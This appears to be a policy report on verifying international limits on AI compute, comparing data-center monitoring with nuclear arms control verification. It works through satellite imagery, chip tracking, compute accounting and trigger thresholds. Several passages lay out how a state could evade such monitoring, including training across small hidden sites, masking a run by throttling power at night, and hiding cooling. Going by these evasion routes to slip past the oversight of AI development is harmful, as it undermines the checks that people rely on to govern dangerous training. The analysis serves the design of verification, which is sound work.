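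Better chips also make a covert cluster easier to hide, because the same compute fits in a smaller site. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 19,000 H100e need about 39 MW, well above the detection floor, but with the chips expected in 2028 they would need less than 4 MW. China's reliance on less efficient chips currently makes a covert Chinese cluster easier to find.

### Training across several sites

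A state could also divide its hidden chips among several sites and train one model across them, even without the fast connections of a single cluster. In common decentralized methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically combine their changes. Combining less often reduces the data they send, but the copies drift further apart and training becomes less efficient.

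Companies already train AI models across several of their own sites, which they connect with fast private cables. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers. Training over ordinary internet connections is much less advanced. In February 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test of one method on a model with a billion parameters. Clark (2025) imagined a future in which thousands of distant computers trained models together, undetected by the monitoring systems that many policy proposals rely on.

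Public runs have since become much larger than that test, but are still far from the frontier. The company Prime Intellect had already trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents in late 2024. Training it on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 6e22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. In early 2026, participants in Templar, an internet network, trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using nearly 5e23 FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a two-hundredth of 1e26 FLOP.

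Training across distant sites can be only modestly slower. Prime Intellect reported that its chips were busy 83% of the time when spread across continents, and 96% when all were in the United States. Losing 17% of the working time would raise the requirement for a 1e26 FLOP run from 19,000 H100e to about 22,000. The actual requirement would probably be higher, because combining the model copies less often also makes each operation less useful, and nobody has publicly shown how large that loss would be at this scale.

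MIRI used a simulator based on published experiments to estimate the cost at larger scales. MIRI found a loophole in its own proposed agreement, which required clusters above a certain size to be registered but would have had trouble catching a network of smaller ones. It proposed counting the chips' memory as well as their speed, which it calculates would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation, so real networks could perform better or worse.

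Decentralized training weakens any evidence that depends on the size of a single site. Under a limit of 500 MW per site, a country could still connect three 400 MW sites, and photographs would show each one within the limit. Counting a country's total capacity would solve this problem for visible sites, but the state could keep each hidden site below the detection floor. At the efficiency expected in 2028, the 500,000 H100e of the imagined Chinese project would fit in about ten 10 MW sites.

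A state with more sites also has more chances to make a mistake. If each of ten sites had an independent 10% chance of exposure in a year, investigators would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. With 30 sites, the chance would be 96%. MIRI notes that inspecting one site might reveal its links to the others, though the state could deny that a small cluster was part of anything larger. Investigators who found a 10 MW site would still have to prove what it was doing.

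## What arms control shows about monitoring from a distance

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles. A satellite could photograph a missile silo, but not the warheads on the missile inside. So the two governments made agreements that limited silos, and they checked compliance mainly by satellite.

### Counting silos instead of warheads

The first of these agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces a State Department account of the intensive research into how to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow, barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. It also limited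 the United States to 44 modern missile submarines and 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviet Union to 62 submarines and 950 tubes.

Under Article V of the agreement, each side would check the other with its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other side's, and would not use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The negotiators left "national technical means" undefined. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, explains that the ambiguity was intentional because it gave both sides flexibility in choosing methods.

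The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue. This worried the United States enough that it stated on record how important it considered the places where crews fitted out and berthed submarines. The same wording in an AI agreement would leave a similar gap, because China's indoor substations and Amazon's data centers without visible fans would not count as deliberate concealment.

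The agreement did not limit warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States concentrated on fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The number of warheads could therefore grow while the number of silos stayed frozen, much as compute could grow under a limit on megawatts.

The second agreement, SALT II, dealt with this through counting rules. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, if a country had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every operational launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher in the Soviet areas of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever missile it held. New or converted launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had to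 look different from the outside. The Soviet Union also promised to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that satellites could distinguish them from bombers.

These rules let the parties limit visible objects as a stand-in for the hidden ones that worried them. Nobody had to find out what was in a given silo, because both sides had agreed to assume the worst. A similar rule for AI could treat every building as if it held the most efficient chips available. That could more than double the estimated compute at Huawei's Horinger campus. Compute that China probably doesn't have would then count against its limit, so it would want either a generous limit or a way to prove that its chips were less efficient.

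The parties also needed somewhere to argue about ambiguous images, so they set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could question the other in private. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists "special-purpose silos" among alleged Soviet breaches of the 1972 freeze, and identifies them as launch control facilities. Digging for a launch control facility can look a lot like digging for a missile silo, which would have broken the agreement.

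The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986.

### The 1963 test ban

Nine years before the first SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. They had already tried to stop testing without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would halt testing if nobody else tested. That autumn it joined the United States and Britain in a pause that lasted almost three years, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Some American officials worried that the Soviets were testing in secret, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Moscow ended the pause openly, announcing on August 30, 1961 that it was testing again.

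Outsiders could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. Akalovsky, an American who took part in the talks, recalled in an oral history published by ADST (2016) that Washington wanted inspections when a "wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious. The United States maintained that a country could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. The dispute was over how many inspections would make up for this limit on detection.

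A chronology in Time and the State Department's history give the numbers:

| Date | Inspections per year, American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | More than zero | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4, which Khrushchev took to be an American offer |
| February 1963 | 7 | Perhaps 2 or 3 |

The confusion in December 1962 came from two informal conversations between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

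Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first, but reducing false alarms would still have helped more than four extra visits.

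The Soviets became interested in automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". Kennedy told Khrushchev that his scientists wanted far more than the two or three the Soviets offered. His science adviser thought too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the boxes to replace inspections.

In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection because he thought it would help Western spies, and he didn't trust American assurances that it wouldn't. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and finished it in ten days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

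The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was its main purpose. But nuclear testing continued underground for three more decades. Kennedy had won over the military by promising an aggressive underground program. Kimball and Boese think that the end of visible explosions also weakened public pressure for a full ban.

The treaty was worth having because the visible tests did harm of their own. It is less clear that large data centers do. If the danger comes from the models trained in them, limiting large sites would help only to the extent that developers couldn't train equally dangerous models at small ones.

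### Silos near Yumen and a reactor in Syria

Private researchers can now do some of the work that once required a spy satellite. In June 2021 the Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth, working with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in northwestern China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) describes how he found them. Builders had put a shelter over each silo, and the silos were about 3 km apart. The same kind of shelter stood at a known training area, where parts of a silo lay in the open.

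The images had a resolution of only 3 m, but they covered wide areas almost every day. A sharper image covers about 30 square miles, so an analyst who already knew where the site was would still have needed more than 20 of them to cover it. The researchers at first missed the early work and dated the start of construction to after February 2021. It had actually begun in March 2020, 15 months before the news came out.

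A few weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists found a second missile silo field near Hami. *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* estimated that it would eventually have about 110 silos. The images showed shelters over only 14 and cleared ground for another 19, and the rest were extrapolated from the grid layout.

Neither discovery revealed how many missiles China would install. Jeffrey Lewis strongly suspected that China was building more silos than missiles to make an American attack harder to plan, while Eveleth took no position. FAS calculated that the new silos could raise the number of warheads on Chinese ICBMs from about 185 to 415 if each held a missile with one warhead, or to more than 875 if each missile carried three. The images were good evidence of construction, but they left the number of warheads uncertain by more than a factor of two.

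Syria's reactor at al Kibar was much harder to identify, even for governments. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials had signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea from 2001, and in 2005 learned that the two countries were working on something in eastern Syria. Analysts then searched images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates River, already finished on the outside.

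Analysts couldn't tell from satellite images what the building in Syria was for. It had no visible cooling system, large power supply or heavy ventilation. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise an outline that resembled a North Korean reactor, and the cooling water went to an underground tank. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images and concluded that the building was a reactor. By then Syria had probably been building it for six years, and it was within months of being able to operate.

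This is a worrying precedent for AI monitoring, because a data center would also be hard to recognize without its cooling and power equipment. But unlike a working data center, the reactor had never run and so gave off no heat.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. They still believed it was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. Israel and the United States responded differently to the same evidence, depending on how much each feared being wrong. Israel considered the threat existential and bombed the site on September 6, 2007. The American government had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force, and it kept the intelligence from the public for seven months to avoid pushing Syria into retaliating.

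Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control, though any undiscovered violations would be missing from that record. For American and Soviet missiles, however, these systems included on-site inspections. An earlier system for civilian nuclear programs focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

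### Satellites in place of inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a study from FAS and Princeton University, examines whether the United States and Russia could go back to relying mostly on satellites. New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, and was due to expire in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and opposed further inspections.

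In January 2025 the American government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after inspections end. That seems right, but American analysts only had to look for changes to forces they already knew well, because Russia had declared the locations of its bases and the treaty had allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the world's AI chips.

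The study's main proposal is "cooperative technical means", under which each country would help the other's satellites monitor it. An American analyst might choose a silo and a time, and Russia would open the lid as the satellite passed. Each country could paint identifying codes on its bombers' wings. The host country could lay metal chains across the roads at warhead storage sites, and radar satellites would detect whether a truck had moved them.

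Some of this would be difficult with commercial satellites. In a 30 cm image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellite images are at least three times sharper, as President Trump revealed in 2019 by posting a classified image of an Iranian launch site. Loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would also have to pass more often than that to be sure of seeing it.

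Satellites also couldn't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. Morić and Korda answer that counting everything that looks like a warhead still sets an upper limit on the number of real warheads. They accept that small violations might escape notice, and aim to detect a buildup large enough to matter strategically. They suggest at one point that the scheme could provide as much transparency as New START did, but elsewhere they expect it to be less effective at first. The more cautious claim is easier to believe, since no two countries have tried the full scheme.

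### How far data centers resemble silos

Large AI data centers share the features that made missile silos easy to monitor. They stay in one place, take months or years to build and need heavy equipment. The main obstacle is that many other buildings look like data centers, whereas a grid of deep shafts in a desert is almost always for missiles. The number of data centers is a smaller problem. SALT II would have allowed each side 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, more than the estimated number of large data centers worldwide in 2023.

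A silo also has only one purpose. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles with biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one may learn trade secrets. Daley places large AI clusters between the two cases. They are conspicuous industrial sites, but the same chips can serve customers, permitted research, spies and the military. To find out whether a training run had exceeded a limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running, which a rival would also want to know for other reasons.

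Daley fears that better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder. A government that worries about spying will restrict access. The remaining uncertainty will give opponents of the agreement in the rival state a reason to demand more proof, and that demand will make the first government worry more about spying. This is plausible, and the 1963 talks followed much the same course. The argument applies less to satellite photographs, because rivals can take those without an agreement.

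Some arms control rules are harder to apply to data centers because private companies own them. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles and could order their forces not to hide them. To make the same promise about data centers, Washington would probably need a law that bound Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI. This is awkward but has a precedent in civilian nuclear energy. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and inspectors regularly check the material inside.

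Chips also change much faster than missiles did. Silo designs have been fairly standard for decades, and SALT II limited any increase in a silo's internal volume to 32%, which restricted the size of the missile it could hold. Compute has no such limit and can grow severalfold in a building without an increase in power, as Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site.

The biggest difference may be how much a violator could gain. Both superpowers had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, so a few hidden launchers would not have decided a war. Daley warns that AI may offer no such balance. If a temporary lead could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival, and even a small violation might matter a great deal. Late discovery would also be harder to remedy. A country caught with an illegal silo can fill it in, but by the time anyone finds an illegal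 training run, its owner may already have copied the model to other sites.

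## Using physical signs to check an agreement

The SALT negotiators limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Governments that wanted to limit AI could set rules on the size of data centers, the number of chips, the amount of training, or the abilities of finished models. Although the danger comes from the models, outside evidence works best for checking rules about buildings.

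| Rule | Signs that bear on it | What a violation would look like | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No site above a set IT power | Cooling equipment, substation, generators | Cooling for far more than the limit | Indoor cooling, how much capacity is spare |
| No new large sites | Land clearing, foundations, permits | A new foundation or roof | Converted factories, new chips in old halls |
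| A national limit on chips | Factory output, sales, customs records, total power capacity | More sales or power capacity than the declared chips explain | Smuggled or stored chips, unreported domestic production |
| No training run above a set FLOP | Site size, which limits what one site could do | Ordinary operation | What the chips compute, and whether distant sites work together |
| No model above a set level of ability | None | Nothing unusual | The model itself |

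A limit on site size would need a wide margin for error. Suppose the United States and China capped each site at 300 MW of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error (a factor of 1.4), a site of exactly 300 MW has about a 10% chance of being estimated at more than 420 MW, if errors are equally likely in both directions. The two governments might agree to raise a concern only when the estimate exceeds 420 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, this threshold would catch a 600 MW site about 91% of the time, but a 420 MW site only half the time. More photographs wouldn't help much, because estimates based on the same fans would repeat the same error.

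A halt on new construction is easier to check because outsiders can see whether a new foundation has been laid. But the agreement would have to define construction. Huawei added cooling towers to one finished building at Horinger, and Google could multiply the compute at its Omaha site by replacing the chips. The agreement would have to say whether each of these changes is allowed, and outsiders could see the new cooling towers but not the new chips.

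If an agreement limits the number of chips, images can show that a country has declared too few. A million chips that draw 2.1 kW each, including overhead, need 2.1 GW of IT power. If a country declared a million chips but had visible cooling for 4 GW at its AI sites, it would have to explain the difference. A match between the declaration and the cooling would prove much less, since the country could also have undeclared chips in storage, which use no electricity.

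Whether images can help check a limit on training depends on the threshold. Under the assumptions of the 300 MW example at the start, a single site would need about 155 MW of IT power to perform 1e27 FLOP in 90 days. Images would help less with a limit of 1e24 FLOP, because one standard 72-chip rack could reach it in about three months.

Signs visible from outside a building give no evidence of what a model can do. A developer could train a much more dangerous model at the same site by using better algorithms or data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect verification might not be enough. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed below a training limit or passed a safety test, but someone would still have to show that the limit or test addresses the real danger.

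### Training and serving look the same from outside

The same chips can train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. Both jobs turn nearly all the electricity into heat, so they need the same chillers and substation.

Power use over time might help show whether a data center is training a model or serving users. Demand from users rises and falls during the day, while a training run can draw steady power for weeks. But companies often fill quiet hours with other work, and a state could disguise a training run by slowing it down every night. If this cut the average speed to 80%, a 90-day run would take about 113 days. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a state is trying to deceive inspectors. They expect better results if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then learn what each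 kind of work looks like on that hardware.

Checking the network is more promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, whereas a chip that serves users mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the site, which would be enough for text but too slow for training updates. A group of 128 recent chips could still perform about 1.7e24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly a sixtieth of what it takes to train a recent leading model. Verifying these limits would require someone to enter the data center and check the cables.

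### Why the proposals start with chips

Wasil and colleagues describe five methods that need no consent, and add three kinds of inspection (of data centers, chip factories and AI developers) and two mechanisms built into chips (location tracking and automatic reporting of banned uses). They acknowledge that to detect an unauthorized training run, inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

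Scher and Thiergart would also search for data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable, because training can be decentralized and chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate.

One method is to establish where the chips are at the start, from factory records, declarations and inspections, and then keep them under observation. Inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras. Later chips might have a built-in location check. A server would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 5 milliseconds would mean the chip is no more than 500 km away. However, a state that extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign replies could fake its location.

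Chip tracking has its own gaps, as the smuggling estimates and Huawei's unreported production show. Remote sensing can help because uncounted chips still need power and cooling to run. If chip records showed that 100,000 chips had disappeared between a factory and their declared destination, analysts would also have an urgent reason to examine new substations that they might otherwise ignore.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), goes furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4e24 FLOP to train.

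Satellites can't detect a single rack, so the draft agreement bans groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 35% utilization, a group of 16 would take almost three years to reach 1e24 FLOP. It could reach 1e22 FLOP in about ten days, so small unapproved runs could still escape notice.

To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply records and mandatory reports with intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblowers. It could also carry out challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a place it suspects. Scher and colleagues think voluntary registration would not be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Physical signs would help mainly with finding the chips, because once inspectors had found them, they would at first need continuing physical access to tell whether the owner was training a new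 model or running an old one.

Baker and colleagues give satellite images an even smaller part. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features in the chips, which could record what the chips do
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
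- national intelligence

The paper lists satellite images and open-source information separately, as less robust supplements. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's researchers, had already doubted that images could track computing power. This ranking seems right for the confidential rules on models, data and code that the paper covers, but too low for a simple limit on construction. Intelligence agencies could also use their own satellites as part of the sixth layer.

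The chip features, network taps and sensors are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### From declarations to devices

These proposals fit together because they address different problems. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could occur at a hidden site or during unexplained hours at a known one. Satellites can help find a hidden site, but they are almost useless for checking how chips were used during unexplained hours.

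A workable agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its large sites, including their locations, IT power and chips. The other government would then compare the declaration with images, permits and sales records, looking for contradictions. Checking specific claims is much easier than estimating everything from scratch. Inspectors would settle any remaining contradictions, and devices in the data centers would monitor what the chips did after the inspectors left.

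Scher and Thiergart describe one use of such devices as "compute accounting". The owner keeps a register of what the chips did, and inspectors check parts of it, for instance by repeating some of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The owner doesn't have to explain every hour, only enough to show that a banned run couldn't fit into the rest:

Chip-hours to explain = total chip-hours − chip-hours needed for a banned run

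A site with 100,000 H100e has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 35% utilization, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 40 million of them, so the owner would have to account for at least 81% of the total to rule out a run of that size. If the limit were 1e24 FLOP, the owner would have to account for 99.8%, which would leave very little room for broken meters, lost records or work that a company wanted to keep secret.

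### A 200 MW site that looks like 400 MW

Suppose the cap is 300 MW per site and China has declared one site at 200 MW. An American satellite photographs about 240 air-cooled chillers there. American analysts would expect about 120 at a 200 MW site, based on the ratio observed at Colossus 2, so they estimate this site's IT power at 400 MW.

That estimate is below the 420 MW at which the two governments agreed to suspect a breach of the cap. But it is twice the declared figure, and if Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve, only about one accurately declared site in 240 would be overestimated by at least that much. The declaration therefore gives the analysts a reason to investigate that the cap alone would not.

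They still couldn't conclude that China was lying. Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared sites secretly had twice their declared power. About five of those 10 would appear at least twice as large as declared, but so would about four of the 990 honest sites. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because large errors, like the one in the first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site, may be more common than a bell curve suggests.

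The analysts would first check that the units were chillers, then look at the substation. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 400 MW of IT power needs 560 MW in total. If the substation had three 150 megavolt-ampere transformers, one of them in reserve, it could supply only about 300 MW. Unless the site also had its own power plant, the analysts could end the inquiry. Suppose instead that they count five transformers, enough for about 600 MW with one in reserve, and that a winter image shows snow on half the chillers. The snow suggests that those units are idle but doesn't show why.

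The United States now asks China for an explanation in private, as the superpowers did under SALT. China replies that half the chillers are for an expansion and the halls they will serve are empty. Inspectors can test this without seeing any code. At 1.2 kW per chip plus overhead, 200 MW would support about 1,330 racks of 72 chips, and 400 MW about 2,660. The inspectors count the racks, read the main power meter and compare some serial numbers with the chip register.

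If inspectors find 2,660 racks, China has made a false declaration and broken the cap. If they find 1,330, the declaration was true, but China could later fill the empty halls without changing anything visible from above. The two governments would therefore have to leave a power meter or cameras at the site, remove the extra chillers, or count the site as 400 MW from then on.

China might also refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. The agreement could go further and make the refusal itself a violation, so that nobody would have to prove what was inside.

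All this would have to happen quickly. A 400 MW site could perform about 8.6e26 FLOP in 30 days, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. If an agreement allowed several months for questions and replies, a cheater could finish a training run before anyone inspected the site.

### Whether an agreement could work without inspections

Supporters of a coarse agreement can argue that governments already have what they need to check it. The largest AI sites are very hard to miss, and rivals can photograph them without permission, so the agreement wouldn't give inspectors an opportunity to spy. Small violations would go undetected, but a government that wanted to double the size of its biggest sites would have to do it in view of foreign satellites. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means "a valuable starting point". Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against worst-case thinking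 in verification and urges governments to prepare the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. Even MIRI's draft has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Skeptics can reply that the agreement would limit the wrong thing. Companies could stay under a 300 MW cap by training across several sites, and a site near the detection floor could still train a leading model. This problem is more serious given Daley's point about temporary leads, because even a small violation could matter. Scher and colleagues argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot rule out misuse unless they know where chips are and have physical access to them.

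The skeptics are right that satellite imagery, however extensive, would not justify giving up a military advantage in return for a promise not to train a particular dangerous model. Their argument is weaker for an agreement meant only to slow the construction of the largest sites, because outsiders can observe that construction directly. Such an agreement might gain some time and would give both governments practice in resolving disputes.

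A limit that is easy to verify may still be hard to negotiate. The only two known sites with more than 1 GW of IT power are American, and the largest Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found are far smaller. A cap of 1 GW would therefore restrict the United States immediately but have little effect on China for now. American negotiators would probably want something in return, such as a limit on chip production, which outsiders can't check nearly as well.

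### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not announced any limit on data centers, chips or training. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said the two countries would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." They would also set up a communication channel for incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

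By November the plans included sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help with rules on what models can do, where physical signs are no use. The two governments might also use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious building, but neither has said it is meant for that.

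After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. A satellite photo could show the data center that runs a military system, but not whether an officer approved the system's decision.

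The United States and China are still competing over chips during the talks. The American rule on chips rented abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under license because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China keeps buying few American chips, American sales records will reveal less about its computing power.

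Researchers are preparing for verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issues are tariffs and the trade truce.

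## Using physical signs as triggers

The United States or China could make a conditional commitment without waiting for a treaty. For example, the United States might announce that it will not enlarge its biggest data centers as long as no Chinese site exceeds 1 GW of IT power. Evidence of a larger Chinese site would then be the trigger that ends American restraint and allows the United States to expand again.

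A promise like this suits two governments that prefer holding back together to racing, but would race rather than hold back alone. The condition makes it less risky to go first. It also gives China a reason to stay below 1 GW, since a larger site would bring back American competition. Success is still far from certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause as a game and finds that racing remains a stable outcome even when both countries would gain from holding back.

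China would also have to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two big obstacles. A penalty for breaking the promise might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously powerful, and a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made it. A halt in construction is easier to believe than a promise about future weapons, because China could check it every month and stop relying on it as soon as cranes returned to the sites.

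### What a trigger needs

Both governments must be able to see the trigger, and it must come early enough for them to respond. It should also be expensive to fake and hard to dispute. The three main kinds of evidence meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Evidence | Visible to both sides? | Early enough? | Costly to fake? | Hard to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes, if both have satellites | Weeks or months before a new site opens, up to two years for additions to a known site | Costly to make a site look bigger, cheaper to make it look smaller | Yes for a new building, no for its megawatts |
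| Filings | Many American ones, fewer Chinese ones | Often years ahead | No, a Texas developer can request power for little more than the price of a study | The wording is clear, but developers abandon many projects |
| Chip data | Partly, since companies keep most sales records private | About three months before the chips run | Costly to inflate, but smuggling hides chips | No, the plausible range often spans a factor of two |

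Satellite images are better triggers than filings or chip data. Filings are too easy to make and withdraw, but they can show analysts where to point a satellite. Chip data would be an especially poor trigger for China's side of an agreement, because Huawei doesn't report its sales.

The governments could reduce disputes by choosing a trigger they can count. At Colossus 2's ratio of chillers to power, a 1 GW site needs about 605 air-cooled chillers, so the promise could lapse at 605 chillers of that size, whatever their true output, similar to the counting rules in SALT II. The parties would need a separate number for each type of cooling, and a builder would have an incentive to switch to a type the agreement didn't cover.

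How early a trigger must give warning depends on how fast the other side could catch up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 32, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. Gan assumes the payoffs and growth rates, so the dates are only illustrative. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a trigger may give enough warning in the first year but not in the third.

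Responding to a breach also takes time, because a country that had stopped completely could not quickly start a new data center. To respond quickly, it would have to keep land, grid connections and half-finished buildings ready, and its rival might see these as preparations to break the promise.

### A 1 GW limit

Suppose American analysts estimate the IT power of a Chinese site at 0.8 GW. Epoch AI's error figure (80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4) is enough to calculate the chance that the site is really above 1 GW, if the errors are log-normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a ratio scale:

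σ = ln(1.4) / 1.28 = 0.263

Chance that the site exceeds the limit = Φ(ln(estimate / limit) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of an error on the ratio scale, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For an estimate of 0.8 GW, the chance of a breach is about 20%. To be 95% confident of a breach, the analysts would need an estimate of about 1.54 GW. The formula treats all sizes as equally likely before the analysts make their estimate. If China very rarely built sites above 1 GW, the chance of a breach at an estimate of 0.8 GW would be below 20%.

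Even the largest known sites would leave some doubt about whether they exceed 1 GW. The formula alone gives a probability of 80% for Colossus 2, at an estimated 1,246 MW, and 55% for Amazon's New Carlisle site, at 1,037 MW. Company statements reduce this uncertainty at American sites, but a secretive builder would not make any.

The governments would have to choose in advance which estimate sets off the trigger. A low threshold produces false alarms at honest sites, and a high one misses breaches:

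| Estimate that sets off the trigger | Chance that a site with this estimate exceeds 1 GW | False alarm at a 0.9 GW site | Missed breach at a 1.3 GW site | Missed breach at a 2 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 GW | 20% | 67% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.0 GW | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1.2 GW | 76% | 14% | 38% | 3% |
| 1.4 GW | 90% | 5% | 61% | 9% |
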